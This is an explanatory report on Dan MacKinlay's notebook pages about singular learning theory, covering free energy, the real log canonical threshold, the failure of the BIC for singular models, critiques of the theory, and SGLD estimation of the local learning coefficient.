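# Dan MacKinlay's notebook pages on singular learning theory and its relevance to AI alignment

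## MacKinlay's notebook and the ideas its pages assume

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same or nearly the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry. *Singular learning theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, recommends two textbooks, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (the "green book") and *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (the "grey book"). Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have since used SLT to study what networks learn and how. Episode *31* of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, introduces SLT as a theory of Bayesian statistics "broad enough in scope to encompass deep neural networks".

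Dan MacKinlay, a machine-learning researcher in Melbourne, keeps a public online notebook, and five of its pages touch on SLT. Their subjects range from the mathematics to an unsuccessful grant application.

### Dan MacKinlay

In February 2020, MacKinlay was writing a doctorate in statistics with Zdravko Botev at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, according to a self-description preserved in Aldrich (2020), *Followed Dan MacKinlay (danmackinlay.name)*. MacKinlay later became a research scientist at Data61, the information technology laboratory of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

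The research there dealt with the practical problem in Bayesian statistics of how to revise beliefs about a very large system, such as the weather, when new measurements arrive. *Gaussian Ensemble Belief Propagation for Efficient Inference in High-Dimensional, Black-box Systems* (MacKinlay, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2024) represents those beliefs by a modest collection of simulated states and passes compact summaries of them between the parts of a model. This avoids storing the full table of how every variable varies with every other, whose size grows with the square of the number of variables. A shorter solo paper, *The Ensemble Kalman Update is an Empirical Matheron Update* (MacKinlay, 2025), proves that two communities had been using the same correction under different names. Both versions compare the measurement a simulated state predicts with the real one and shift the state in proportion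 to the difference. Neither paper is about SLT, but they show that MacKinlay came to the theory with experience of approximating Bayesian calculations too large to do exactly. The size of such calculations is also the main practical difficulty in applying SLT to neural networks.

By the end of 2025 MacKinlay was moving into AI safety. In a notebook entry called "Hanging out my shingle", MacKinlay announces turning down a post pursued for a decade and offers consulting on AI safety from February 2026. In 2026 the Alignment Journal, a new venue for theoretical work on alignment, named MacKinlay and Jess Riedel as its two managing editors. Its announcement also lists MacKinlay as a founding member of LAIR2, the Melbourne AI Safety Hub, and as a research resident at the London Initiative for Safe AI. The managing editors run the journal's operations and strategy, and a senior editorial board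 makes the scholarly decisions. The journal gives MacKinlay a working tie to one of SLT's leading advocates, Murfet, who sits on that board and is Head of Research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies SLT to alignment.

MacKinlay has made one short public statement outside the notebook about the place of SLT among approaches to safety, in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Mackinlay*, an undated profile from the CSIRO years. Asked for an example of research interests, MacKinlay chose game-theoretic models of how AI systems and people might shape one another's behaviour over repeated encounters. MacKinlay argued that such models depend little on how a system does its inference and that they take account of action, and described them as "complementing technical results such as singular learning theory" and as somewhat under-explored. MacKinlay thus treats SLT as one useful line of work among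 several, but does not estimate how much it will achieve.

### The notebook

MacKinlay's homepage, *Welcome to Dan's brain*, describes the site as a "higgledy heap of half-finished notebooks and occasional polished essays". The site contains a million words, according to its entry on Quarto, the software that builds the site. Its subjects range from sleep and headaches to the denoising equations behind image generators. Many entries are working notes on what MacKinlay has been reading and may be revised at any time.

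Some notes grow into more formal work. The notebook page "Ensemble Kalman updates are empirical Matheron updates" has nearly the same title as the 2025 paper on ensemble updates. Another page became a long LessWrong post, *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, though MacKinlay left a worked example on the blog because retyping the mathematics would have been tedious. He warns at the start of that post: "Expect errors. Find the errors. Tell me about them." The whole notebook calls for the same caution. It is good evidence of what MacKinlay was reading and found worth recording, but weaker evidence for any technical claim, which needs support from the underlying literature.

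A copy of the homepage from December 2025 carries an index with a summary of one sentence for each entry, written in the style of an old novel's chapter headings ("Wherein…"). Five entries matter for SLT:

- "Singular Learning Theory" applies algebraic geometry to the singularities in the loss surfaces of neural networks with more parameters than they need. Singularities are, roughly, points where the set of best parameters stops being smooth. The page introduces the local learning coefficient (LLC) as an effective dimension, a measure of how complex the network is around one trained solution.
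- "Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient", subtitled "Singular Learning Theory's prodigy", covers the measurement of that number by random sampling near the trained parameters, and provides implementations. MacKinlay also maintains *lambda_hat*, a public code repository for testing such estimates.
- "Developmental interpretability" traces how networks change during training. Its topics include abrupt transitions in the geometry of the loss, critical learning periods and a way of comparing training runs that start from different random seeds, with SLT brought in among the tools.
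- "Proposal: OpenPhil Career Transition" sets out a failed application to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which estimation of the LLC with Murfet was one of two research pathways.
- "ILIAD2" records a Bay Area unconference, a meeting whose participants largely set the programme. ILIAD is an organisation that supports mathematical research on alignment, and in forum comments MacKinlay calls its conferences a precursor of the journal. The summary mentions a phase transition in SLT, along with a neural-network version of a conjecture that, loosely put, very unlikely-looking behaviour in a computation always has an explanation.

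This report describes these five pages from their index sentences alone, but the opponent-shaping post and the lambda_hat documentation are available in full. The index sentences are undated, and they show what a page is about but seldom what MacKinlay thinks of it.

In the notebook's index, "Singular Learning Theory" and "Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient" have the same ten keywords, including "AI safety", "physics" and "statmech" (statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts). Neither has the keyword "Bayes", though MacKinlay attaches it to dozens of other entries, including "Developmental interpretability". These choices may reflect only a filing habit, but the physics keywords fit the subject because SLT borrows its central quantity, the free energy, from statistical mechanics.

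### From a coin to the free energy

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and sees seven heads. A statistical model of the coin is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each value of a parameter $w$, which here is the probability of heads. The tosses come from a true distribution $q(x)$ that nobody observes directly. *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory* starts with this setup and assumes that the samples are independent and that $q$ never changes. It acknowledges that this is a simplification, since an intelligent student would ask the teacher for more informative examples.

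The likelihood of a parameter is the probability it gives to the data. For this sequence of tosses it is $w^7(1-w)^3$, which is about 0.0022 at $w=0.7$ and 0.0010 at $w=0.5$. Products of many probabilities soon become unmanageably small, so statisticians take the negative logarithm and divide by the number of observations $n$. The result is the loss,

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{\log p(X_1|w) + \cdots + \log p(X_n|w)}{n}.$$

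A low loss means that the data are probable under that parameter. For the coin, the loss is lowest at $w=0.7$, where it equals 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a fair coin. The same description fits neural networks, with $w$ standing for all the network's weights together. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual training loss is this average.

Ten tosses may mislead, and the learner would really like to be close to $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance that remains:

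$$K(w) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)}.$$

The divergence $K(w)$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the coin's true bias is 0.7, then $K(0.7)=0$ and $K(0.5)\approx 0.082$. With unlimited data, the loss equals $K(w)$ plus a constant that reflects the coin's own randomness, so 0.082 is also the gap between the two losses above, and lowering the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. If the true distribution lies outside the model, no parameter brings $K$ to zero. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and MacKinlay discusses the consequences on a separate page, "M-open, M-closed, infrabayesianism".

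A Bayesian does not settle on one value of $w$. The prior $\varphi(w)$ spreads probability over the possible values before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule reweights it by the likelihood to give the posterior:

$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

With a flat prior, seven heads in ten give a posterior that peaks at 0.7 and has a mean of two thirds, because the prior pulls the mean slightly towards the middle. The exponential has the form that physicists use for a system at a fixed temperature, with $nL_n(w)$ as the energy. Parameters become exponentially less likely as their loss rises, but a broad basin of fairly good parameters can hold more probability than a narrow basin of excellent ones.

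The denominator $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data after averaging over its parameters. For the coin it is exactly 1/1320. Multiplying the probabilities predicted for each toss in turn gives the same number. With a flat prior, the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $i$ tosses is $(h+1)/(i+2)$. If the seven heads come first, their probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, which multiply to 1/8. The three tails then get 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11, and the product of all ten is 1/1320. The marginal likelihood therefore measures how well a model predicts while it is still learning, and poor early predictions lower a flexible model's score.

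The free energy is the negative logarithm of this quantity, $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so a lower free energy means a better model of the data. (MacKinlay's page "ELBO" covers the variational free energy, an upper bound that equals $F_n$ only when the approximate posterior matches the true one.) The table compares a model that must learn the coin's bias with one that assumes the coin is fair, as the number of tosses grows and the share of heads stays at 70%.

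| Tosses | Total loss at the best-fitting bias | Free energy, bias unknown | Free energy, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.11 | 7.19 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 61.09 | 63.26 | 69.31 |
| 1,000 | 610.86 | 614.18 | 693.15 |

After ten tosses, the evidence favors the fair-coin model. A bias of 0.7 fits the data better, but there is still too little data to justify an extra parameter. By a hundred tosses the evidence favors the biased-coin model, and by a thousand it does so overwhelmingly.

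The penalty for the parameter is the gap between the second and third columns, which is 1.08, then 2.17, then 3.32. It rises by about 1.15, or half the natural logarithm of ten, each time the data grow tenfold, so it grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$. This happens because more data narrow the range of plausible biases. The posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.045 to 0.014, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The share of the prior inside that range shrinks at the same rate, and the negative logarithm of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$. On this account, complexity is the rate at which the share of good parameters shrinks as the data grow.

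For a well-behaved model with $d$ parameters, this penalty applies once per parameter, for a total of $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$. Neural networks are not well behaved in this sense. Liam Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains Watanabe's remedy, which replaces $d/2$ with the real log canonical threshold $\lambda$, a number that depends on the geometry of the best parameters.

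Training a network normally ends at a single setting $w^*$, with no posterior in sight. To apply the theory there, researchers restrict the integral to a small ball $B_\gamma(w^*)$ of radius $\gamma$ around that setting. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), on networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, writes the resulting local free energy as

$$F_n(B_\gamma(w^*)) = -\log\int_{B_\gamma(w^*)} \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

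When the data are plentiful, this quantity comes close to a sum of two terms:

$$nL_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n.$$

The first term favours solutions that fit the data, and the second penalises complexity. The error in the approximation grows no faster than $\log\log n$, far more slowly than either term. The coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$ is the LLC in MacKinlay's pages. It multiplies $\log n$, so two solutions with equal loss but different $\lambda$ can differ in free energy, and the posterior favours the one with the smaller $\lambda$.

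The integral has an exact answer for the coin, but for a network with 100,000 weights it runs over 100,000 dimensions, and nobody can evaluate it directly. Researchers instead draw random parameter settings from an approximation to the posterior near $w^*$ and estimate $\lambda$ from how much higher the loss is on average at those settings than at $w^*$.

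## The page on singular learning theory

Dan MacKinlay consistently presents the local learning coefficient as a way of counting how many parameters a network really uses. His SLT page introduces it as an effective dimension, and his index lists it again under "Degrees of freedom in NNs". That entry also covers minimum description length, a way of judging a model by how briefly it can encode the data, and SANE, an effective parameter count that adjusts for the sharpness of the loss. The documentation of lambda_hat, in the danmackinlay code repository, describes the coefficient as the "effective local dimensionality of a model around a trained optimum".

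### Regular and singular models

In classical statistics the count is simply $d$, the number of parameters. This works for models that statisticians call regular. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, give the two conditions: different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite. The entries of that matrix are

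$$I_{ij}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(x|w)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(x|w)}{\partial w_j}\right],$$

and they record how strongly the predicted probabilities respond when the parameters move. For the bent coin the matrix is the single number $1/(w(1-w))$, which is always positive. A degenerate matrix means that a small step in some direction leaves the predictions unchanged, at least to first order.

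Neural networks break both conditions. Many of them use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. Doubling every weight into such a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Such symmetries exist throughout the parameter space. Murfet told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that they are boring and that the interesting degeneracies differ from one solution to another.

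Two very small models show the difference. In both, the right answer is always zero, and the inputs are scaled so that the constants equal one.

- A linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two independent inputs. Its divergence from the truth is $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a bowl with a single lowest point.
- A network with one input and two layers predicts $w_1w_2x$. Its divergence is $K = w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The best parameters form a cross made of the two axes.

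On an arm of the cross, away from the centre, one weight can change freely. At the centre, either weight can change, but not both at once. The centre is the singularity because the set of best parameters has no single direction there.

### Why the BIC fails

The classical penalty of $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near its lowest point $\hat w$ with a quadratic bowl. The posterior then becomes a normal distribution, and the integral for the marginal likelihood has a closed form:

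$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL_n(\hat w)}\,\varphi(\hat w)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det J}}.$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat w$. If the model contains the true distribution, $J$ approaches the Fisher matrix as the data grow. Taking the negative logarithm and keeping only the terms that grow with $n$ gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models:

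$$\text{BIC} = nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n.$$

For the bowl, $\det J = 4$ and the derivation works. For the cross, $\det J = 0$ at all of the best parameters, so the formula divides by zero. The true $Z_n$ is finite, but the approximating normal distribution has unlimited width in the flat directions because it leaves out everything beyond the second derivatives. The BIC drops the determinant, so users still get a number and no warning of the problem.

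Rao proves in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* that the BIC overstates the penalty by $(\tfrac{d}{2}-\lambda)\log n$, and that $\lambda = r/2$ in a regression of rank $r$. With 100 parameters, rank 10 and 10,000 data points, the BIC penalty would be about 461, while the correct penalty would be about 46. Murfet and colleagues conclude that a statistician who trusted the BIC would almost never choose a large neural network.

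One way to correct the count is to discard the free parameters and count the rest, which works if the loss is locally a sum of squares. With ten parameters and a loss of eight squares, two parameters are free and $\lambda$ is half of the remaining eight, or 4. But at the centre of the cross all the second derivatives vanish, so this method gives a count of zero. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* points out that this would be ridiculous, because the loss does depend on the weights.

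### Volume, λ and multiplicity

Watanabe's count uses the volume $V(\varepsilon)$, the prior probability that a parameter's divergence is at most $\varepsilon$. With a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, $V(\varepsilon)$ is $\pi\varepsilon/4$ for the bowl and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$ for the cross.

| Permitted divergence ε | Share of parameters, bowl | Share of parameters, cross |
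|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time the standard tightens a hundredfold, the bowl loses 99% of its acceptable parameters, and the cross loses less than 90%. In general, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. The bowl has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. The cross has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$, and the extra logarithm comes from good parameters crowding around the centre. Stretching the bowl to $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$ changes $c$ but not $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ does not measure how steep a valley is.

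Strictly, the effective dimension is $2\lambda$, which is two for the bowl and one for the cross. Every regular model has $\lambda = d/2$, so its effective dimension is $d$. The effective dimension can also be a fraction. For example, a single parameter with $K = w^4$ has $\lambda = \tfrac14$, which gives an effective dimension of one half.

The volume is harder to read off for most loss surfaces, so the theory uses algebraic geometry. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) relies on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. If $K$ is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, some change of variables turns it locally into a product, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. The change also scales volume by a factor proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. Each variable $u_j$ that appears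 in $K$ has a ratio $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The smallest ratio is $\lambda$, and $m$ is the number of variables that share it. If the change of variables needs several overlapping patches, $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio across all of them.

The cross is already a product, with $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and no stretching. Both ratios are ½, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$. The bowl needs one substitution, $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$, which turns $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ into $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$. The factor $1+u_2^2$ is never zero, so only $u_1^2$ matters. The substitution stretches volume by $|u_1|$, so the ratio is $(1+1)/2 = 1$, which agrees with the area of the disc.

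$\lambda$ depends on the true distribution as well as the architecture. Murfet and colleagues found in small networks that a simpler true distribution gives a lower $\lambda$. The prior can also affect it. Jeffreys' prior, a classical choice meant to be neutral, gives no weight to singular points. Watanabe notes that it raises $\lambda$ to at least $d/2$, which removes the advantage.

### The free energy of a singular model

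The posterior multiplies each parameter's prior weight by a factor that falls off like $e^{-nK}$. Parameters with $K$ much above $1/n$ therefore contribute almost nothing, and the marginal likelihood behaves like the volume $V(1/n)$. Taking the negative logarithm of that volume and adding the loss at a best parameter $w_0$ gives Watanabe's expansion:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n.$$

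At $n = 10{,}000$, the penalty is $\log n$, or about 9.2, for the bowl and $4.6 - 2.2$, or about 2.4, for the cross. The BIC penalty is 9.2 for both models, because both have two parameters. The expansion leaves out a term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. Exact integration, ignoring sampling noise, gives 9.45 for the bowl and 3.01 for the cross, so the approximation is close for the bowl and rougher for the cross. If both models fit the data equally well, the marginal likelihood of the cross is about 630 times that of the bowl.

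The same formula also gives the prediction error. The expected error on the next data point is how much the free energy grows when that point is added, minus the randomness in the data. Since $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$ is close to $\lambda/n$, a Bayesian learner whose model contains the true distribution has an average error of about $\lambda/n$.

### How the preferred solution changes with more data

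A large network has many candidate solutions that differ in loss and degeneracy. Watanabe divides the parameter space into regions and shows that the region with the lowest local free energy dominates the posterior. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) develops the local version of $\lambda$ into a complexity measure for deep networks.

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, but a $\lambda$ that is 5 lower. The higher loss counts $0.001n$ against the simple solution, and the lower $\lambda$ counts $5\log n$ in its favor. At $n = 10{,}000$ these terms are 10 and 46, so the simple solution holds almost all the posterior probability. The terms are equal at about 54,500 data points, and beyond that the complex solution is more probable. The change is abrupt, with the odds going from about 100 to 1 for the simple solution at 49,400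 data points to 100 to 1 against it at 59,600. The terms left out of the expansion could move the crossover by about 1,100 data points for each unit by which they differ between the two solutions.

Watanabe adds that the region with the lowest free energy need not be the one that predicts best. In this example, one term makes the complex solution's expected error 0.001 lower than the simple one's, and another makes it $5/n$ higher, so the complex solution predicts better beyond 5,000 data points. The posterior shifts to it only after another 49,500, because the free energy sums the errors of every prediction since the first, and the complex solution's early predictions are worse.

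Watanabe sees such jumps as a problem for AI alignment because they make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong. Watanabe also describes two other difficulties that singularities cause. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so inspecting the parameters cannot show whether a model has learned what its designer intended. For the same reason, no single weight has a fixed meaning, and nobody can choose a prior for it from knowledge of the world.

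### Does the theory add anything to counting?

Erdil (2023), in *My impression of singular learning theory*, suggested that a much simpler argument gives the same insight. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of settings, and many of them compute the same function. Erdil assumes that training with random noise ends at each setting with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss. The chance of ending at a function $f$ is then proportional to

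$$N(f)\,e^{-\beta L(f)},$$

where $N(f)$ is the number of settings that compute $f$ and $\beta$ depends on the learning rate. If $N(f)$ is large, a few bits of information about the weights are enough to specify $f$, so $f$ is probably simple. Training therefore leans towards simple functions, and the argument needs no algebraic geometry. One commenter noted that the idea goes back to the 1990s.

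Defenders replied in the same discussion that the volume definition of $\lambda$ is essentially Erdil's count in continuous form and requires only calculus. Resolution of singularities is a tool for computing $\lambda$. Counting settings is no easier, because $N(f)$ depends on the details of floating-point arithmetic.

Another commenter pointed out that every point on the cross in the two-weight network computes the same function, so counting settings per function cannot explain why the posterior gathers at the centre. Erdil answered that treating nearly identical functions as the same recovers the effect, but conceded that this describes only one level of precision. Erdil saw little use in knowing which of several equivalent settings a network reaches, and could not name a new prediction that followed from it.

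In the model-selection example, suppose the simple solution's advantage stayed at 46, its value at 10,000 data points, as it would if it depended only on the number of settings. The posterior would still switch to the complex solution, but at about 46,000 data points instead of 54,500. Counting settings therefore also predicts the switch. SLT adds that the penalty for complexity grows with the data, and gives the rate. This is a real addition, though a smaller one than the amount of mathematics might lead one to expect. Murfet instead emphasizes that different kinds of solution have different degeneracy and that a Bayesian learner moves between them in jumps.

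Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, goes further than Erdil and denies that SLT offers any explanation of why neural networks generalise. The $\lambda/n$ law implies that a Bayesian learner predicts well if $\lambda$ is small for the true distribution. It does not refute Skalse, because it does not explain why a standard network should have a small $\lambda$ for the patterns in language or images.

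### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

All of these theorems concern a learner that averages over the whole posterior. Engineers instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data, and they keep only the final weights. The theory also describes what happens as the number of data points grows, whereas training curves show what happens over successive steps. Murfet told Filan that carrying predictions from one to the other is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". His group treats the similarity between the two processes as a hypothesis to test, and has looked for matching stages in the training of small language models.

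In a regular model, the best-fitting parameter setting predicts as well as the full Bayesian average once the data are plentiful. In a singular model, that setting has an error of about $C/n$, compared with $\lambda/n$ for the Bayesian average, and Murfet and colleagues explain that $C$ is generally larger than $\lambda$. They tested this on small networks by training each network, freezing its early layers and sampling from the posterior over at most 18 weights in the last two layers. Even this partial averaging improved on the single trained setting, while the Laplace approximation had errors at least ten times those of the other methods. A low $\lambda$ therefore does not guarantee an error of $\lambda/n$ for the network that an engineer deploys.

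Training may also stop long before the weights settle into anything like a posterior. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) discusses the idea that stopping early creates "pseudo-singularities", in which many functions reach the same loss after a given number of steps, lowering the effective dimension and perhaps helping the network generalise. If so, the effective dimension depends partly on when training stops, which Watanabe's formula has no term for. The post describes the dynamics as very hard to model except in simple cases.

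Another difficulty would remain even if gradient descent were perfectly Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory is exact for large enough $n$, but warns that its errors may be enormous for networks with very many parameters and realistic amounts of data. It also objects that the theorems require an exact singularity. For example, adding $0.000001(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the cross makes the centre the only best point. The model is regular there, so $\lambda$ jumps from ½ to 1. Yet at 10,000 data points the free energy changes by at most 0.02, and the formula with $\lambda = 1$ becomes accurate only beyond about a trillion data points. In practice, the useful number describes the loss surface at the scale the data can resolve, and it may differ from the $\lambda$ in the theorem.

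Carroll, who wrote the DSLT series, is more hopeful. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* acknowledges that Bayesian learning differs from gradient descent but calls it "very possible" that the Bayesian insights carry over to modern deep learning.

MacKinlay's index sentence on SLT mentions neither the objection about counting nor the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Two other entries cover topics related to that gap. "Probabilistic neural nets" notes that exact Bayesian inference over a network's weights is intractable. "Fractal and self-similar behaviour in neural networks", which has the same ten keywords as the SLT page, describes the irregular paths that gradient descent takes through the loss surface. Neither entry's summary mentions SLT.

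## The page on estimating the local learning coefficient

For most neural networks, nobody can carry out the change of variables that would give λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. In his index, Dan MacKinlay describes this as "probing a hot, tethered posterior" around the trained weights. The sampler is a preconditioned form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the inverse temperature is $1/\log n$, and a Gaussian term is the tether. Lau and colleagues introduced this estimator, mostly using plain SGLD.

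### What the estimator measures

The estimate at a trained setting $w^*$ is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n},$$

where the average runs over parameters drawn from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

The bracketed term in the first formula is the mean excess loss. With 10,000 data points, $n\beta$ is about 1,086, so a mean excess loss of 0.0046 gives $\hat\lambda \approx 5$.

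This works because of the volume law. Near $w^*$, the volume of parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, and the posterior weights each of them by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The mean excess loss is therefore

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

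and multiplying by $n\beta$ leaves λ.

The argument holds for any β, so raising the temperature has another purpose. An ordinary posterior has β = 1. At 10,000 data points the higher-temperature posterior has β ≈ 0.11, which flattens it and reduces the influence of chance features of the dataset. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates a theorem of Watanabe's that limits the variance of $\hat\lambda$ to roughly $\lambda/(2\log n)$ if the model contains the true distribution. For λ = 5 and 10,000 data points, this limits the standard deviation to about 0.5. A hundred times more data lowers that limit only to 0.43.

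Multiplicity causes a separate error that a better sampler would not fix. For the cross $w_1^2w_2^2$ on the square used earlier, λ is 0.5, but exact integration without a tether gives an estimate of 0.39 at 10,000 data points and 0.42 at a million. The extra logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate, and this effect shrinks very slowly as the number of data points grows.

The tether keeps the samples from drifting along flat directions into other solutions, but if γ is too large, the tether affects the samples more than the loss does. On the bowl $w_1^2+w_2^2$, where λ = 1, with 10,000 data points, a γ of 1 makes almost no difference to the estimate, but a γ of 100 lowers it to 0.96 and a γ of 10,000 lowers it to 0.18. Flat directions have no curvature, so even a weak tether affects sampling along them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026)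 varied only the sampler's settings on one trained network and found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered quantity equals the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved it or worked out the conditions.

### Drawing the samples

SGLD starts at $w^*$ and repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(n\beta\, g + \gamma(w-w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta.$$

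Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the tether pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise spreads them out. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

Lau and colleagues regard the step size as the most important setting, and the bowl example shows why. The table gives the expected estimate with 10,000 data points, exact gradients and a negligible tether, averaged over the last 5,000 of 50,000 steps.

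| Step size | Estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.64 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 2.19 |
| 0.002 | diverges |

The samples have not had time to spread out at the smallest step size. Large steps make them overshoot and end up spread too widely, and above a step size of about 0.0018 each overshoot is larger than the last.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of this bias as an open problem for the LLC. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) derives the leading term of the bias for SGLD in general. Part of it comes from noisy gradients, and the rest remains at every batch size. The overestimates in the table come from the part that remains, so larger batches would not remove them.

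When the true value is unknown, a user has to judge the step size from indirect signs. Lau and colleagues use the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical error. They calculate this probability without rejecting any steps, and recommend a step size that keeps its average between 0.90 and 0.95. They also wait until the loss stops rising before they count any samples, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. A negative estimate usually means the sampler has found a lower loss than at $w^*$, so either $w^*$ was not a local minimum or the samples have left its neighbourhood.

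Preconditioning deals with surfaces that are steep in some directions and shallow in others, where a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress along the shallow ones. The RMSProp version divides each weight's step size by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient, and adjusts the noise to match. Lau and colleagues tested a simpler, hand-set version on the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks. They varied the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same apart from statistical error.

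### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks provide a check because Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their λ in 2024. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its parameter space is highly degenerate. For two square matrices of width $h$ and a target matrix of rank $r$, the formula reduces to

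$$\lambda = \frac{(h+r)(3h-r)}{8},$$

plus 1/8 if $h-r$ is odd. The cross is the case $h=1$, $r=0$, which gives ½. With a width of 100 and a rank of 10, the network has 20,000 parameters and λ = 3,987.5, whereas a regular model of that size would have λ = 10,000.

Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to 100 million, with up to 40 layers. They lowered the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half, so that the degeneracy varied. Each estimate used 100,000 or a million synthetic data points, batches of 500 and a γ of 1. The sampler ran for 10,000 or 50,000 steps, and they kept the last tenth. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range. They remained accurate when the researchers first trained the network and then used the same data to estimate the coefficient at the trained solution.

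This is strong evidence that the estimator can work at scale, but the largest class contained only 54 experiments, and some runs diverged. The tuning advice also came largely from experience with these same networks, and users with another kind of network have no known answer to check their estimates against. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the best solutions, while the sampler measures λ at just one of them. Lau and colleagues expect little difference between the two in these networks but aren't certain.

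A smaller experiment compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. The two methods agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD took much less computation. Using small batches therefore did little harm here. But both samplers used the same step size, so both could have failed to explore in the same way.

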